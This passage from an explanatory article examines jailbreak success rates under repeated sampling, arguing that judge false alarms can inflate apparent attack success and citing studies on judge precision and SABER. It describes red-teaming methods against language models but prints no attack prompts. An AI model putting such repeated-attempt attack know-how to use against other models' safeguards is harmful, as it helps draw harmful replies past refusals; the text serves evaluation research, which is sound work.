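However, $p$ can be exactly zero for one attacker and positive for another. A weak attacker may repeat variations of a few ideas that the target always recognises, and more of the same won't help. Typing tokens at random would eventually produce every prompt, including the one in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, but producing a particular prompt of six 20-token sentences from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take about $10^{600}$ attempts. The theorem limits what a defender can guarantee against an attacker with unlimited computation, while the capability results describe attackers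 who make few attempts.

### Successes that are really the judge's mistakes

In all these experiments, success means that a judge, usually another model, called the reply harmful, and judges make mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability $f$. The apparent chance of success per attempt is then

$$p + (1-p)f$$

which is above zero even if $p$ is zero. With $f$ = 0.001, a model that never gives a harmful reply appears to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts and on nearly all of them after 10,000. A judge with any false alarms on every request will therefore hide a ceiling if the attack runs for long enough.

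False alarms are common. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged during attacks on four open models. They considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. These were hard cases because every reply had already been flagged once, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary replies. But an attack that keeps trying until a judge flags a reply selects for such hard cases.

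In Biroli's data, one judge flagged 4.4% of the smaller Qwen model's replies as successful attacks, but a human check found that only 14% of those flags were correct. That implies an average of about 380 false alarms in 10,000 attempts at each request. By this judge's count, the attack succeeded at least 90 times on each of the 400 requests, but false alarms alone might have produced much the same result.

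A stricter judge flagged 0.3% of the replies, and 79% of its flags were correct. When Biroli counted only replies that both judges flagged, 39 of the 400 requests had no successful attack in 10,000 attempts. The judges may have missed successes on some of these requests, because people rated about 3% of the replies that both judges had passed as harmful. The sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

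Feng and colleagues treat the judge as part of the attack, so SABER's accuracy measures how well it predicts the success rate a judge will report. That rate may differ from how often the model gives harmful responses. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends correcting success rates for the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful, and collecting several flagged replies per request. If 22% of flagged replies are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten is harmful is 92%. But the errors may not be independent. If the model never gives a harmful reply to some request, all ten flags for that request are wrong.

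Repeated attempts also seem to produce real successes. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that drawing many replies still found many more harmful replies than drawing one, even after a correction for false alarms. The correction often reduced the success rate less for repeated attempts than for single ones, because most successful runs contained several flagged replies. Requests with only one or two flagged replies are the most doubtful, and there are usually few enough to check by hand.
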